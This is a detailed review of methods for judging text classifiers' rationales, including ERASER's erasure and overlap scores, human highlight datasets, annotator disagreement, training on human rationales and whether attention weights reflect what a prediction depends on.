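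ERASER evaluates the token scores of attribution methods with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To compute it, one lowers a threshold from the highest token score to the lowest and records precision and recall at each step. Suppose a method ranks four tokens in the order "dull", "film", "lifeless", "the", and the annotator marked "dull" and "lifeless". Precision is 1 when the threshold reaches "dull" and 2/3 when it reaches "lifeless". A common estimate of the area is the average of these two values, 0.83. If "lifeless" had ranked above "film", the estimate would have been 1.

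AUPRC also needs a random baseline, because random token scores get a higher AUPRC when people have marked more of the text. Random scores had an AUPRC of 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.357 on e-SNLI.

### The baselines that select text

DeYoung and colleagues used the erasure scores to test attribution methods, and LIME did particularly well. They also tested select-then-predict models, including two designs that are trained very differently. The first follows Lei and colleagues and trains the selector and predictor together. DeYoung and colleagues trained it once on labels alone and once on labels and human highlights. The second, BERT-to-BERT, trains the selector and predictor separately. One BERT model learns from human highlights which sentences to select (or which tokens, for CoS-E and e-SNLI), and another learns to predict the label from such selections.

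Each cell below gives the classification score followed by token F1. The classification score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 averaged over the classes for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Lei and colleagues' design, labels only | The same design with human highlights | BERT-to-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.708 / 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 0.380 / 0.000 | 0.381 / 0.000 | 0.544 / 0.134 |
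| Movie Reviews | 0.920 / 0.322 | 0.914 / 0.285 | 0.860 / 0.145 |
| FEVER | 0.718 / 0.000 | 0.719 / 0.234 | 0.877 / 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 / 0.000 | 0.655 / 0.456 | 0.633 / 0.412 |
| CoS-E | 0.476 / 0.000 | 0.477 / 0.331 | 0.344 / 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 / 0.379 | 0.917 / 0.692 | 0.733 / 0.701 |

When trained without human highlights, Lei and colleagues' model had no overlap with those highlights on five of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the zeros on MultiRC and CoS-E to the training procedure. A zero could mean either that the selector chose nothing or that it chose only words that people hadn't highlighted.

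Models whose rationales overlapped more with human highlights did not reliably classify better. On FEVER, training the joint model with human highlights raised its token F1 from 0 to 0.234 but hardly changed its classification score. On e-SNLI, BERT-to-BERT had slightly better overlap than the joint model trained with highlights, but a much worse classification score.

BERT-to-BERT's results on FEVER and Movie Reviews probably differ so much partly because it selects whole sentences. FEVER's annotators also marked whole sentences, but the evidence marked in Movie Reviews is often a short phrase. BERT-to-BERT can be compared fairly with the jointly trained models only on some datasets, because on Evidence Inference, BoolQ and FEVER the jointly trained models used older word representations instead of BERT.

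DeYoung and colleagues treated all these models as faithful by design and did not compute erasure scores for them, so even the FEVER model with no overlap counts as faithful.

DeYoung et al. called ERASER's scores a starting point and left open how best to measure faithfulness. They released the test sets publicly, partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled. They preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" because no single metric had priority.

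### Later datasets and tools

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) applied ERASER's scores to hate speech. Its dataset contains 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab, each classified by three crowd workers as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers also highlighted the tokens that explained their choice, about five of the 23 in an average post. With rationales from LIME, the most accurate classifier had the lowest IOU F1 (0.112) but the best comprehensiveness (0.500).

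Many of the labels in this dataset may be wrong. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed the 597 test posts on which a new classifier disagreed with the original label. They judged 335 of the labels problematic, about 17% of the 1,922 labels in the test set. They did not review the posts on which the classifier and the label agreed.

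The *ferret* library (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) made such tests easier to run. It includes four attribution methods, ERASER's erasure and overlap scores, and several datasets, including Movie Reviews and HateXplain. It works directly with models from Hugging Face, a large public repository. Its erasure scores differ from ERASER's because, by default, it drops tokens that count against the predicted class and averages over the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of tokens, instead of ERASER's five lengths between 1% and 50%.

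Nearly all early datasets were in English. Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 datasets with human explanations in 2021 and knew of only one that wasn't in English. *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) added about 3,000 highlighted pairs of original and altered texts in English and nearly as many in Chinese. HateBRXplain, which Muscato and colleagues used for their Portuguese classifiers, contains about 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians.

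*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) contains word-level highlights for 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts. Agreement between annotators was only moderate to substantial at first, but overall kappa was between 0.81 and 0.85 after further guidance sessions and another round of annotation. Rehman and colleagues calculated erasure scores for their trained classifiers but not for the large language models they prompted, because those models' answers came without probabilities.

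### How recent papers use the scores

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still presents comprehensiveness and sufficiency as metrics for the faithfulness of rationales. But papers that use these terms do not always use ERASER's definitions. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, uses the normalised scores from Carton and colleagues, for which higher sufficiency is better. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes sufficiency as how well the rationale predicts the correct label. ERASER's formula uses the predicted label, so the two measures can differ when the model is wrong.

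*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reports erasure scores for a model trained to produce its own rationales. It also calculates a single performance score by adding token F1, IOU F1 and comprehensiveness, then subtracting sufficiency. In this combined score, a gain in plausibility can offset a loss of faithfulness that ERASER's separate scores would show.

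Other changes adapt the metrics to new kinds of input. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) tests a language model that cites tens of features from each patient's record. Hiding all of them at once would remove most of the input, so the paper computes its main comprehensiveness score by hiding one cited feature at a time. A separate test hides the cited features cumulatively and compares the effect with that of hiding random features.

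*ICE* (2026) gives a reason for such controls. It compares ERASER's comprehensiveness, counting scores above 0.5 as a pass, with a test of whether an explanation beats random selections. The two tests disagreed in 44% of 120 combinations of language model, reasoning task and metric. In 92% of these disagreements, the explanation passed on comprehensiveness but failed against random selections, because removing random tokens lowered the output about as much as removing the explanation did. But the 0.5 threshold is *ICE*'s own, and ERASER's attribution results already included random baselines.

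## Are human highlights a sound standard for judging a model's rationales?

Human highlights don't depend on any model, so researchers can collect them once and compare every later system with them. With erasure scores, researchers have to compute them separately for each classifier and can't safely compare raw scores across classifiers.

Highlights can also take little extra time to collect. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. According to a list of datasets from Utrecht University, the workers supported each judgement by copying two or three sentences from the page. Kutlu and colleagues found that this took experienced workers almost no extra time. Marking individual words is slower. In *Explaining Why* (2022), Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues found that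 people took about 2.5 times as long to label film reviews when they also highlighted their reasons.

Expert highlights are a reasonable standard for tasks that consist mostly of finding evidence. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a trial found an effect may need only one short passage from a long article. Whether a passage reports that result doesn't depend on how the system found it.

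Human highlights are a much weaker standard for faithfulness, because a model can be right for reasons that no annotator marked. If the annotator marked only the complaints, a faithful rationale for the classifier that relies on "3/10" gets no credit. DeYoung and colleagues accept that agreement with people doesn't show whether the model relied on the highlighted words. Low overlap is just as ambiguous, because the rationale could be wrong about the model, or the model could reason differently from people.

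### How human highlights score on erasure tests

Carton and colleagues examined this difference by computing the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of human highlights, as if a model had produced them. They used four ERASER datasets (Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI), WikiAttack and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). WikiAttack contains comments by Wikipedia editors, 1,049 of them with highlighted personal attacks. SST contains 9,620 snippets from film reviews. Its annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase, and Carton and colleagues used an algorithm to convert these ratings into highlights.

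They tested four classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network) and RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, the most accurate, the average comprehensiveness of the highlights was between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the dataset. The highlights' average sufficiency score, with the sign converted to match ERASER's, was 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC. So RoBERTa usually lost some confidence when it received only the words people considered sufficient, and often kept much of its confidence without them. The study's baseline is an empty text, so the scores don't show how much better human highlights are than randomly chosen words.

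Some of the poor scores were due to annotators' mistakes. One FEVER claim dates the album *No Way Out* to 1997, but the highlights omitted the album's title, and RoBERTa's confidence fell by 0.995 when it received only the highlights. In other cases, as with the man on the couch, the classifier hadn't learned what makes the highlighted words sufficient. The annotators' thoroughness didn't predict the results either. The Movie Reviews annotators hadn't tried to mark everything, yet their highlights had the second-highest comprehensiveness for RoBERTa.

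When Carton and colleagues normalised the scores against an empty text, weaker classifiers no longer tended to have better sufficiency scores, but the results for logistic regression on SST were misleading. The model often gave its predicted class a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7 on that dataset, so the null difference was small and the highlights looked extremely comprehensive.

They also checked whether a loss of confidence meant worse predictions. When RoBERTa received only the highlights, its accuracy fell on e-SNLI and SST but rose on MultiRC, even though the sufficiency scores on SST and MultiRC were almost the same. Predictions can therefore improve despite a poor sufficiency score, perhaps because the highlights leave out distracting text. Retraining RoBERTa on highlights alone improved its accuracy on highlights in four of the six datasets, and in three of those four it did better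 than a classifier trained and tested on full texts.

### Redundant and irrelevant words

Neither score penalises unnecessary words, since the whole text would do well on both. To detect these, Carton and colleagues randomly dropped a growing share of the highlighted tokens, from none to all in steps of 5%, and recalculated both normalised scores at each step. They call the results fidelity curves.

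Suppose the highlights contain "dull" and "tedious", and either word is enough for a negative prediction. Dropping "dull" from the highlights hardly affects sufficiency, because "tedious" remains. But "dull" returns to the rest of the text and restores the prediction there, so comprehensiveness falls quickly. If two words work only together, as in "not bad", dropping one immediately ruins sufficiency, but comprehensiveness stays high because the returned word can't restore the prediction alone. Dropping irrelevant words has little effect on either score.

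| Dataset | Share of text highlighted | Sufficiency worsens | Comprehensiveness falls | Carton and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 19% | Slowly | Quickly | Redundant words |
| SST | 35% | Slowly | Quickly | Redundant words |
| Movie Reviews | 11% | Slowly | Quickly | Redundant words |
| MultiRC | 23% | Quickly | Quickly, then slowly | Words that depend on each other |
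| e-SNLI | 25% | Quickly | Slowly | Words that depend on each other |
| FEVER | 24% | Quickly | Quickly | Inconsistent |

The paper's text attributes the FEVER result to irrelevant words. But according to the paper's key, irrelevant words make both scores change slowly, and quick changes in both indicate a concise rationale. If the key is right, none of the six datasets shows the pattern expected from highlights full of irrelevant words.

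The redundancy is a problem for overlap scores. If a classifier needs only two of six marked complaints, a rationale containing just those two may be faithful but will lose recall. Carton and colleagues suspect that redundancy is typical of tasks that classify a single text, but caution that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the annotation instructions.

### What annotators are asked to do

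Sullivan and colleagues directly tested how instructions affect highlighting. They had 332 people label the same ten film reviews and highlight their reasons, and gave different groups different instructions or interfaces. How much people marked did not differ significantly across six wordings of the instructions. One wording asked for "the most important words and phrases" and another for "ALL" of them, but the typical participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words under every wording. The exhaustive highlights in ERASER's film reviews cover 19% of the words, so asking for "ALL" the important words and phrases is probably not enough on its own to get exhaustive highlights.

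The interface mattered much more. Participants who could drag the cursor across a phrase marked 14.2% of the words and tended to choose whole phrases such as "worst movie I have seen". Those who had to click each word separately marked 5.7% and tended to choose only "worst movie". People whose instructions asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases" often chose just "worst". A model that selects "worst" would match that highlight perfectly but would be a poor match for the phrases chosen by participants who could drag the cursor.

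Chiang and Lee also found no clear pattern when they varied vague wordings, such as whether a word "supports" the label or is "critical for predicting" it. A more precise instruction, to mark a word if removing it would lower the worker's confidence in the label, produced the shortest highlights on both SST and CoS-E. Following it amounts to running an erasure test on one's own judgement. Worked examples also changed highlight length, depending on whether they showed single words or longer phrases. Some attribution methods scored better against the highlights from particular instructions, so a method's plausibility score depends partly on the annotators' instructions.

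The choice of workers matters too. On CoS-E, about 17% of submissions from a loosely screened group contained no highlights, although the instructions warned that such submissions would be rejected. Even workers with approval rates above 95% sometimes marked only the first word of a text or random words.

The rules for e-SNLI restrict which sentence annotators may highlight, depending on the label:

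- If the second sentence follows from the first, they must mark at least one word in the first.
- If the sentences contradict each other, they must mark at least one word in each.
- If neither is the case and the pair is neutral, they may mark words only in the second.

As a result, a model that correctly uses the first sentence to recognise a neutral pair gets no credit. The rules also reveal the label, because a pair with no highlights in its first sentence must be neutral. A classifier trained on highlights alone could learn this without understanding any of the words. Carton and colleagues kept the token that separates the two sentences, so their classifier could detect an empty first sentence. They think differences in highlight length between the classes probably contributed to e-SNLI's unusual accuracy results. The position of the highlights may also have contributed.

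### When annotators disagree

Sullivan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to Cohen's kappa. Alpha for the labels was at least 0.8 on every review and usually 1, but for the highlights it averaged only about 0.3, even among people with the same instructions and interface. Under one wording of the instructions, a quarter of participants marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%. ERASER's agreement figures are higher, but they aren't directly comparable.

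Most datasets resolve such disagreements by keeping the words that a majority marked. Muscato and colleagues tested alternatives on hate speech, where annotators may disagree because they have different views about what is offensive. They trained BERT models on HateXplain (English) and HateBRXplain (Portuguese). A hard label is the class that most annotators chose, and a soft label preserves the proportions, such as 0.67 for hateful and 0.33 for offensive. Hard highlights contain the words that a majority marked, and soft highlights weight each word by how many annotators marked it.

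They used two training methods. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) trains a classifier to predict the label and attend to the highlighted words at the same time. Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) first trains a model to fill in hidden parts of the highlights, then trains it on the labels. The results below include the soft version of SRA whose rationales overlapped more with the human highlights.

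| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | MRP, hard | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.479 |
| HateXplain | SRA, hard | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 |
| HateXplain | SRA, soft | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.406 |
| HateBRXplain | MRP, hard | 0.902 | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.158 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA, hard | 0.904 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA, soft | 0.909 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.388 |

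On the English data, the MRP classifier had by far the lowest overlap with human highlights but the highest comprehensiveness. On the Portuguese data, the hard SRA classifier scored highest on both. Overlap therefore cannot reliably replace an erasure test. It is especially weak evidence for SRA, which trains the attention partly to match the highlights.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer labels and highlights generally give better results. These figures only partly support that conclusion, since soft training slightly improved token F1 in English but lowered both overlap scores in Portuguese, where the annotators agreed more. Each result also comes from a single random seed, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

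One post shows more clearly how a majority vote can discard the evidence for a minority reading. It attacks people who support "illegal immigration" and "islamic culture refugees", and calls them idiots. Two annotators classified it as hate speech, and the third as merely offensive. Only the third highlighted "idiot". The hard SRA classifier predicted hate speech and selected exactly the six words that at least two annotators had marked. A soft one predicted "offensive" and selected all nine words that anyone had marked. Both rationales match human highlights, but they support different readings of the post.

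### Whose highlights count?

Random disagreement would matter less, because it would average out over many annotators. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, tested whether disagreement is related to age and ethnicity. They analysed highlights from 744 people in six groups: Black, Latino and White annotators, each divided into those under 36 and those over 37. The texts came from SST, CoS-E and DynaSent, a collection of customer reviews. They used only the 522 texts that all six groups had labelled the same way, so that disagreements about labels would not affect the comparison.

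They then extracted rationales from 16 neural classifiers with two attribution methods, matching the rationale length to each group's average. On the sentiment datasets, the rationales generally overlapped more with the highlights of older annotators than with those of younger ones from the same ethnic group, with the exception of young White annotators on SST. On CoS-E, the groups hardly differed. On the sentiment tasks, the highlights of young Black annotators also agreed least with those of other people.

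With one attribution method, token F1 averaged 0.29, and the average gap between a classifier's best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. Some gap would appear by chance among any six groups, especially since only one person per group marked each text. The repeated advantage for older annotators is better evidence of a real difference than the size of the gap. Jakobsen and colleagues also found that larger models tended to classify better but match human highlights less well, and that models that matched a group's labels didn't necessarily match its reasons.

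### Agreement as an aim of its own

Defenders of human highlights can accept most of this and reply that people want more from a rationale than faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues say that a rationale's quality depends on its intended use. When a website removes a comment, its author is entitled to know which words broke the rules. Human judgement is the right standard for deciding whether those words are an insult, because the answer depends on the comment and the rules. Jakobsen and colleagues chose to measure overlap because they wanted to know whose reasoning the rationales resembled.

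If this is the aim, the highlights should come from people who represent those affected by the decision, or from experts in the relevant rules. Low overlap with human highlights can also reveal problems with a classifier. Carton and colleagues note that the model may have learned a spurious association, although checking this requires separate evidence of what the model used.

A good justification can also hide such a problem. Suppose a site bans insults, and its classifier flags the post about refugees because of the word "islamic" but gives "idiot" as the rationale. The insult may well justify removing this post, but moderators who read the rationale would have no warning that the classifier might also remove harmless posts about Islam.

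## Does training on human rationales improve text classifiers?

Human highlights can also serve as training data. When a review is labelled negative, a highlight on "dull" shows the classifier where the evidence for that label is. Researchers hope this extra information will raise accuracy, reduce the number of labelled texts needed, improve results in new domains, or make a model's rationales overlap more with people's. A classifier can improve on one of these outcomes without improving on the others, but papers often don't distinguish between them.

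### Contrast examples

Zaidan and colleagues used their contrast examples to train a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features in a text. Their features were 17,744 words and punctuation marks, and a total above zero meant a positive review. Training looks for weights w that are as small as possible but still satisfy a constraint for every review:

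y(w · x) ≥ 1 − ξ

Here x records which words the review contains, w · x is the sum of those words' weights, and y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The slack ξ allows a review to fall short of the target of 1, but with a penalty.

Each contrast example v, a copy of the review without one highlighted phrase, adds another constraint:

y(w · x − w · v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ′)

The classifier must now favour the correct label more strongly for the original than for the copy, by a margin μ. Suppose a negative review has a total of −1.5, and its copy without "a tedious experience" has a total of −1.4. If μ is 0.3, the difference of 0.1 is too small, so training must either give those words more negative weights or accept a penalty. The full quantity to minimise is:

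½‖w‖² + C Σξ + C′ Σξ′

C and C′ set the penalty for violating each kind of constraint. The original and the copy differ only in the deleted phrase, so subtracting one from the other cancels all other words. Each contrast constraint therefore works like a short extra review made of the highlighted words, which standard SVM software can handle.

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. The gain was statistically significant, but it amounts to only about seven more correct classifications in a test set of 200 reviews. One of the researchers marked all the highlighted phrases in the training reviews.

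Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, replaced the constraints with a model of how people highlight. It chooses the classifier's weights θ and a description φ of the annotator's habits to make both the labels and the highlights r as probable as possible:

p(y | x, θ) × p(r | x, y, θ, φ)

If an annotator marks "a waste of time", the model can attribute the "of" to a habit of marking whole phrases instead of treating it as a sign of a bad film. For reviews without highlights, the second factor, which models the highlights, drops out. Zaidan and Eisner report significant accuracy gains for every annotator and better use of the highlights than with the SVM.

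*Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that automatically generated rationales were as helpful as human ones. For film reviews, much of the benefit may therefore come from directing the classifier to opinion words, which a program can also find.

### Loss terms for neural networks

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures its errors. The usual loss for a label is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training on highlights adds a second term with an adjustable weight λ:

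total loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

Researchers have applied the rationale loss to different parts of the network:

- Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, apply it to attention. They compute the cross-entropy between the human mask and the attention weights in the network's last layer, so attention to unmarked words raises the loss.
- Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, apply it to the selector of a select-then-predict model. The loss is the average cross-entropy between the human mask and the selector's mask, and it replaces the usual penalty for selecting too many words.
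- Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, tried a second output that predicts whether each token was highlighted, with λ = 0.25. They cite Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) as an earlier use of highlights as labels for words or sentences. The two outputs share most of the network, but nothing forces the label to depend on the words that the other output marks.
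- Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) apply it to gradients. The loss adds up the squared gradients at features marked as irrelevant, which discourages the network from relying on them.

### Why copying the highlights gave little

In one passage from the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, Susan invites five friends to a party, and the question is how many people she called. Carton and colleagues show that a select-then-predict model trained without human highlights did not select the word "five" and classified the correct answer as incorrect. The same model classified it as correct when given only the human highlights.

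Human highlights could make text classifiers more accurate. On MultiRC, an ordinary BERT classifier was about 74% accurate when it received only the highlighted text and 68% accurate on full texts. But when Carton and colleagues trained a selector to reproduce the highlights, accuracy was 67.0%, slightly lower than on full texts.

To find out why, they gave BERT altered versions of the human highlights. Dropping highlighted tokens did much more harm than adding the same number of irrelevant ones. The advantage over full texts disappeared once about 40% of the highlighted tokens were missing, and the trained selector had missed 47%. The selector's loss function penalized missed and unnecessary tokens equally, even though missed tokens did more harm.

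About a quarter of the highlights in MultiRC led BERT to the wrong answer, but it got 27% of these cases right when given the full text. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a selector would have needed to find more than 90% of the highlighted tokens to beat the full text.

Carton and colleagues tried four changes:

- a higher penalty for missing a highlighted token;
- selecting whole sentences instead of separate tokens;
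- tagging tokens as important or unimportant instead of hiding the unimportant ones;
- ignoring highlights from which the predictor could not produce the correct label.

They trained 72 versions for MultiRC, 72 for FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI. The table compares the best versions against BERT and against standard supervision of the selector.

| Dataset | BERT accuracy | Accuracy with standard supervision | Best accuracy | Token F1, standard | Token F1, best version |
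|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% | 46.5% | 57.1% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% | 68.4% | 81.2% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 58.7% | 59.6% |

The improvement over BERT was significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. Picking the best of so many versions overstates the method's benefit, so the average effect of each change is more informative. The higher penalty for missed tokens added 1.7 percentage points on MultiRC and 0.7 on FEVER. Using whole sentences helped only on MultiRC. Ignoring unhelpful highlights brought no clear gain on MultiRC and lowered performance by 3.2 points on e-SNLI, possibly because it left too little to learn from.

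The best version for every dataset used tags, so its predictor could still read the whole text. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that this only weakly guarantees that the prediction was based on the tagged words. These models gained accuracy by giving up the stronger guarantee that select-then-predict models normally offer.

### Highlights or more documents?

Highlighting takes time that annotators could spend on labelling more texts. Zaidan and colleagues timed four people, three of whom took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to mark both labels and reasons as to label alone. The fourth took 4.5 times as long. Doing both at once was faster than labelling first and highlighting later, because annotators have to look for reasons anyway when they choose a label.

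On the film reviews, highlights improved the SVM's accuracy at every training size tested. The SVM therefore learned more from each review, but not necessarily from each hour of annotation, because highlighting took extra time. Zaidan and Eisner judged that time worthwhile and added that highlighting only a fraction of the reviews would have brought much of the benefit.

Metzner and colleagues directly compared training on highlights with training on additional documents. Their classifiers used pathology reports from three American cancer registries to predict which of 69 body sites a cancer started in. The training set had 87,252 reports and 96,679 highlighted passages. Specialists had marked these passages when they disagreed with an automatic system's diagnosis, so the highlighted reports were probably not typical.

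Metzner and colleagues added each passage to the training data as a separate short text with its own label. They chose this method after preliminary tests that don't clearly favour it. Adding passages raised the accuracy of their plain model from 0.881 to 0.885, while a version that used the highlights to restrict attention reached 0.897. That version had an extra attention layer, which may explain some of its advantage.

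As a control, they replaced the passages with the same number of additional labelled reports. Macro F1 in the table is the average F1 over all cancer sites, so rare sites count as much as common ones.

| Training data | Plain model: accuracy | Plain model: macro F1 | Model with phrase attention: accuracy | Model with phrase attention: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
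| Reports and all passages | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Adding more reports worked better than adding rationales on every measure, and Metzner and colleagues recommend using annotation time to label more reports when accuracy is the goal. They matched the number of added texts but not the time needed to produce them. The comparison is reasonably fair if highlighting doubles the time per document, as it roughly did for most of Zaidan's annotators. It would be less fair if specialists could mark a passage in seconds while reviewing a report they had to read anyway.

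The study provides little evidence about training with few labelled documents. In their "low-resource" scenarios, Metzner and colleagues added only 100, 500 or 1,000 passages for each of ten common cancer sites, but still trained the classifiers on all 87,252 reports. Overall performance fell slightly in most cases, and results for individual sites were erratic. For thyroid cancer, the plain model's F1 rose from 0 to 0.226 with 100 passages but was only 0.089 with 1,000.

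### Can sufficiency identify useful highlights?

If some highlights improve a classifier and others make it worse, it would be useful to separate them before training. Sufficiency is an obvious criterion to try, since a classifier should learn more from highlights that contain the evidence for the label.

Metzner and colleagues tested whether filtering out some passages helps. Their lenient filter removed passages that lowered the predicted class's probability by at least 0.8 when the classifier received them alone. Their strict filter removed those that lowered it by at least 0.183. For the plain model, macro F1 was 0.571 with all passages, 0.586 with the lenient filter and 0.580 with the strict one. For the other model, it was 0.617, 0.620 and 0.610, respectively. Accuracy hardly changed for either model. Filtering therefore didn't reliably help, and the strict filter did no better than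 the lenient one.

Kamp and colleagues looked for the same relationship across six datasets, using four pretrained networks of similar size (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo). They trained each network three times with attention supervision and three times without. For BERT, datasets with more sufficient highlights tended to benefit more (correlation −0.49), but with six datasets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The relationship was weaker or absent for the other networks. Sufficiency also didn't predict how well a network could learn to identify the highlighted words.

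For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues often found that more sufficient highlights went with fewer correct predictions, the opposite of what they had expected. In a dataset of arguments, BERT was right whenever the sufficiency score was above 0.5, which indicates very poor sufficiency, and wrong whenever it was below −0.5. They conclude that sufficiency mainly measures the influence of the surrounding text, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

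At these extremes, however, the result for a classifier without attention supervision follows from arithmetic, so it isn't independent evidence about what sufficiency measures. Kamp and colleagues track the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one. With two classes, that probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it started above 0.5, meaning the classifier was right, and can rise by more than 0.5 only if it started below 0.5, meaning the classifier was wrong.

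Kamp and colleagues combined the annotators' highlights in the *HateXplain* hate-speech data in two ways, keeping either every word that anyone had marked or only the words that everyone had marked. The first method produced longer highlights, which were more sufficient for all four networks and generally led to larger gains. Words that annotators disagree on may therefore be worth keeping for training, even if a majority vote would discard them.

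### Familiar and new domains

Attention supervision had mixed effects on accuracy in Kamp and colleagues' experiments. They tested 14 tasks from six datasets, several of which came in more than one version. Average F1 rose on six tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo, but many of the changes were tiny. The largest gain raised ModernBERT's F1 on hate speech from 0.50 to about 0.61, though BERT scored 0.66 on the same task without attention supervision. The supervision may have partly made up for poor training settings, since Kamp and colleagues mostly used the defaults.

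There is good reason to expect larger benefits in new domains. A classifier trained to detect arguments about the minimum wage may learn the vocabulary of that topic instead of the general form of an argument. Highlights could direct it to wording that also matters in debates about other topics.

Kamp and colleagues tested rationale supervision on the argument dataset by training and testing on different topics. BERT's F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, compared with a gain of about 1% when the topics were the same. The other three networks did 3% to 7% worse on average with supervision, though these declines could be due to chance. An improvement in one of four networks on one dataset is weak evidence that rationale supervision helps in general.

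Earlier studies also disagree. Kamp and colleagues cite Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2022), who found improvements in both familiar and new domains when classifying the relationship between two sentences. They also cite Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2025), who found that guidance from highlights did not necessarily help in new domains. Generalisation may improve, but this has to be tested for each model and task.

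### Overlap with human highlights

Overlap with human rationales is the easiest of these outcomes to improve because most of the loss terms reward it directly. Carton and colleagues raised token F1 on all three datasets, including e-SNLI, where the gain in accuracy wasn't significant.

Overlap can increase even without such a loss. Metzner and colleagues measured how many highlighted words were among those with the highest attention weights. Training on reports and passages together gave the greatest overlap. One of the model's two attention mechanisms reached a similar level when additional reports replaced the passages, so greater overlap didn't always require highlights.

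Greater overlap also doesn't mean that a classifier depends more on the highlighted words. When Metzner and colleagues removed the highlighted passages from the training reports, the plain model's accuracy was still 0.881, against 0.885 with complete reports. The passages covered only about 4% of the text, and the rest evidently contained enough evidence. Kamp and colleagues found that attention supervision didn't make the highlighted words more sufficient, on average, for BERT and Pythia. The average sufficiency scores were no closer to zero, although the loss had explicitly rewarded attention to those words.

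## Do attention weights pick out the words a prediction depends on?

Attention supervision can make a classifier rely on the highlighted words only if words with large attention weights also have a large influence on the prediction. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether they do. Most of their experiments use recurrent networks with a single attention layer, which are simpler than BERT and later models.

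In such a network, an encoder first turns the tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each position. The attention layer gives each vector h a score by comparing it with a learned vector, and then converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

αᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

Scores of 2, 0 and 0 produce weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The layer adds up the weighted vectors, and the output layer computes the class probabilities from the sum c:

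c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The attention weight αᵢ applies to the encoder's vector hᵢ, not directly to the word at position i. The usual encoder, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the text once in each direction, so each vector can also carry information about other words. In "not bad", the vector at "bad" reflects both words, and the vector at a neighbouring "the" may reflect them too. A vector's contribution to the weighted sum c also depends on its length, so a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 10 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

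### Do the weights agree with other measures?

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when the word is removed. The second measure, called leave-one-out, is a one-word erasure test. For each text, they calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the attention weights and each measure.

With a bidirectional LSTM, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across datasets and classes. The average correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.47. Replacing the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised the correlation with gradients to between 0.50 and 0.79. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information between positions.

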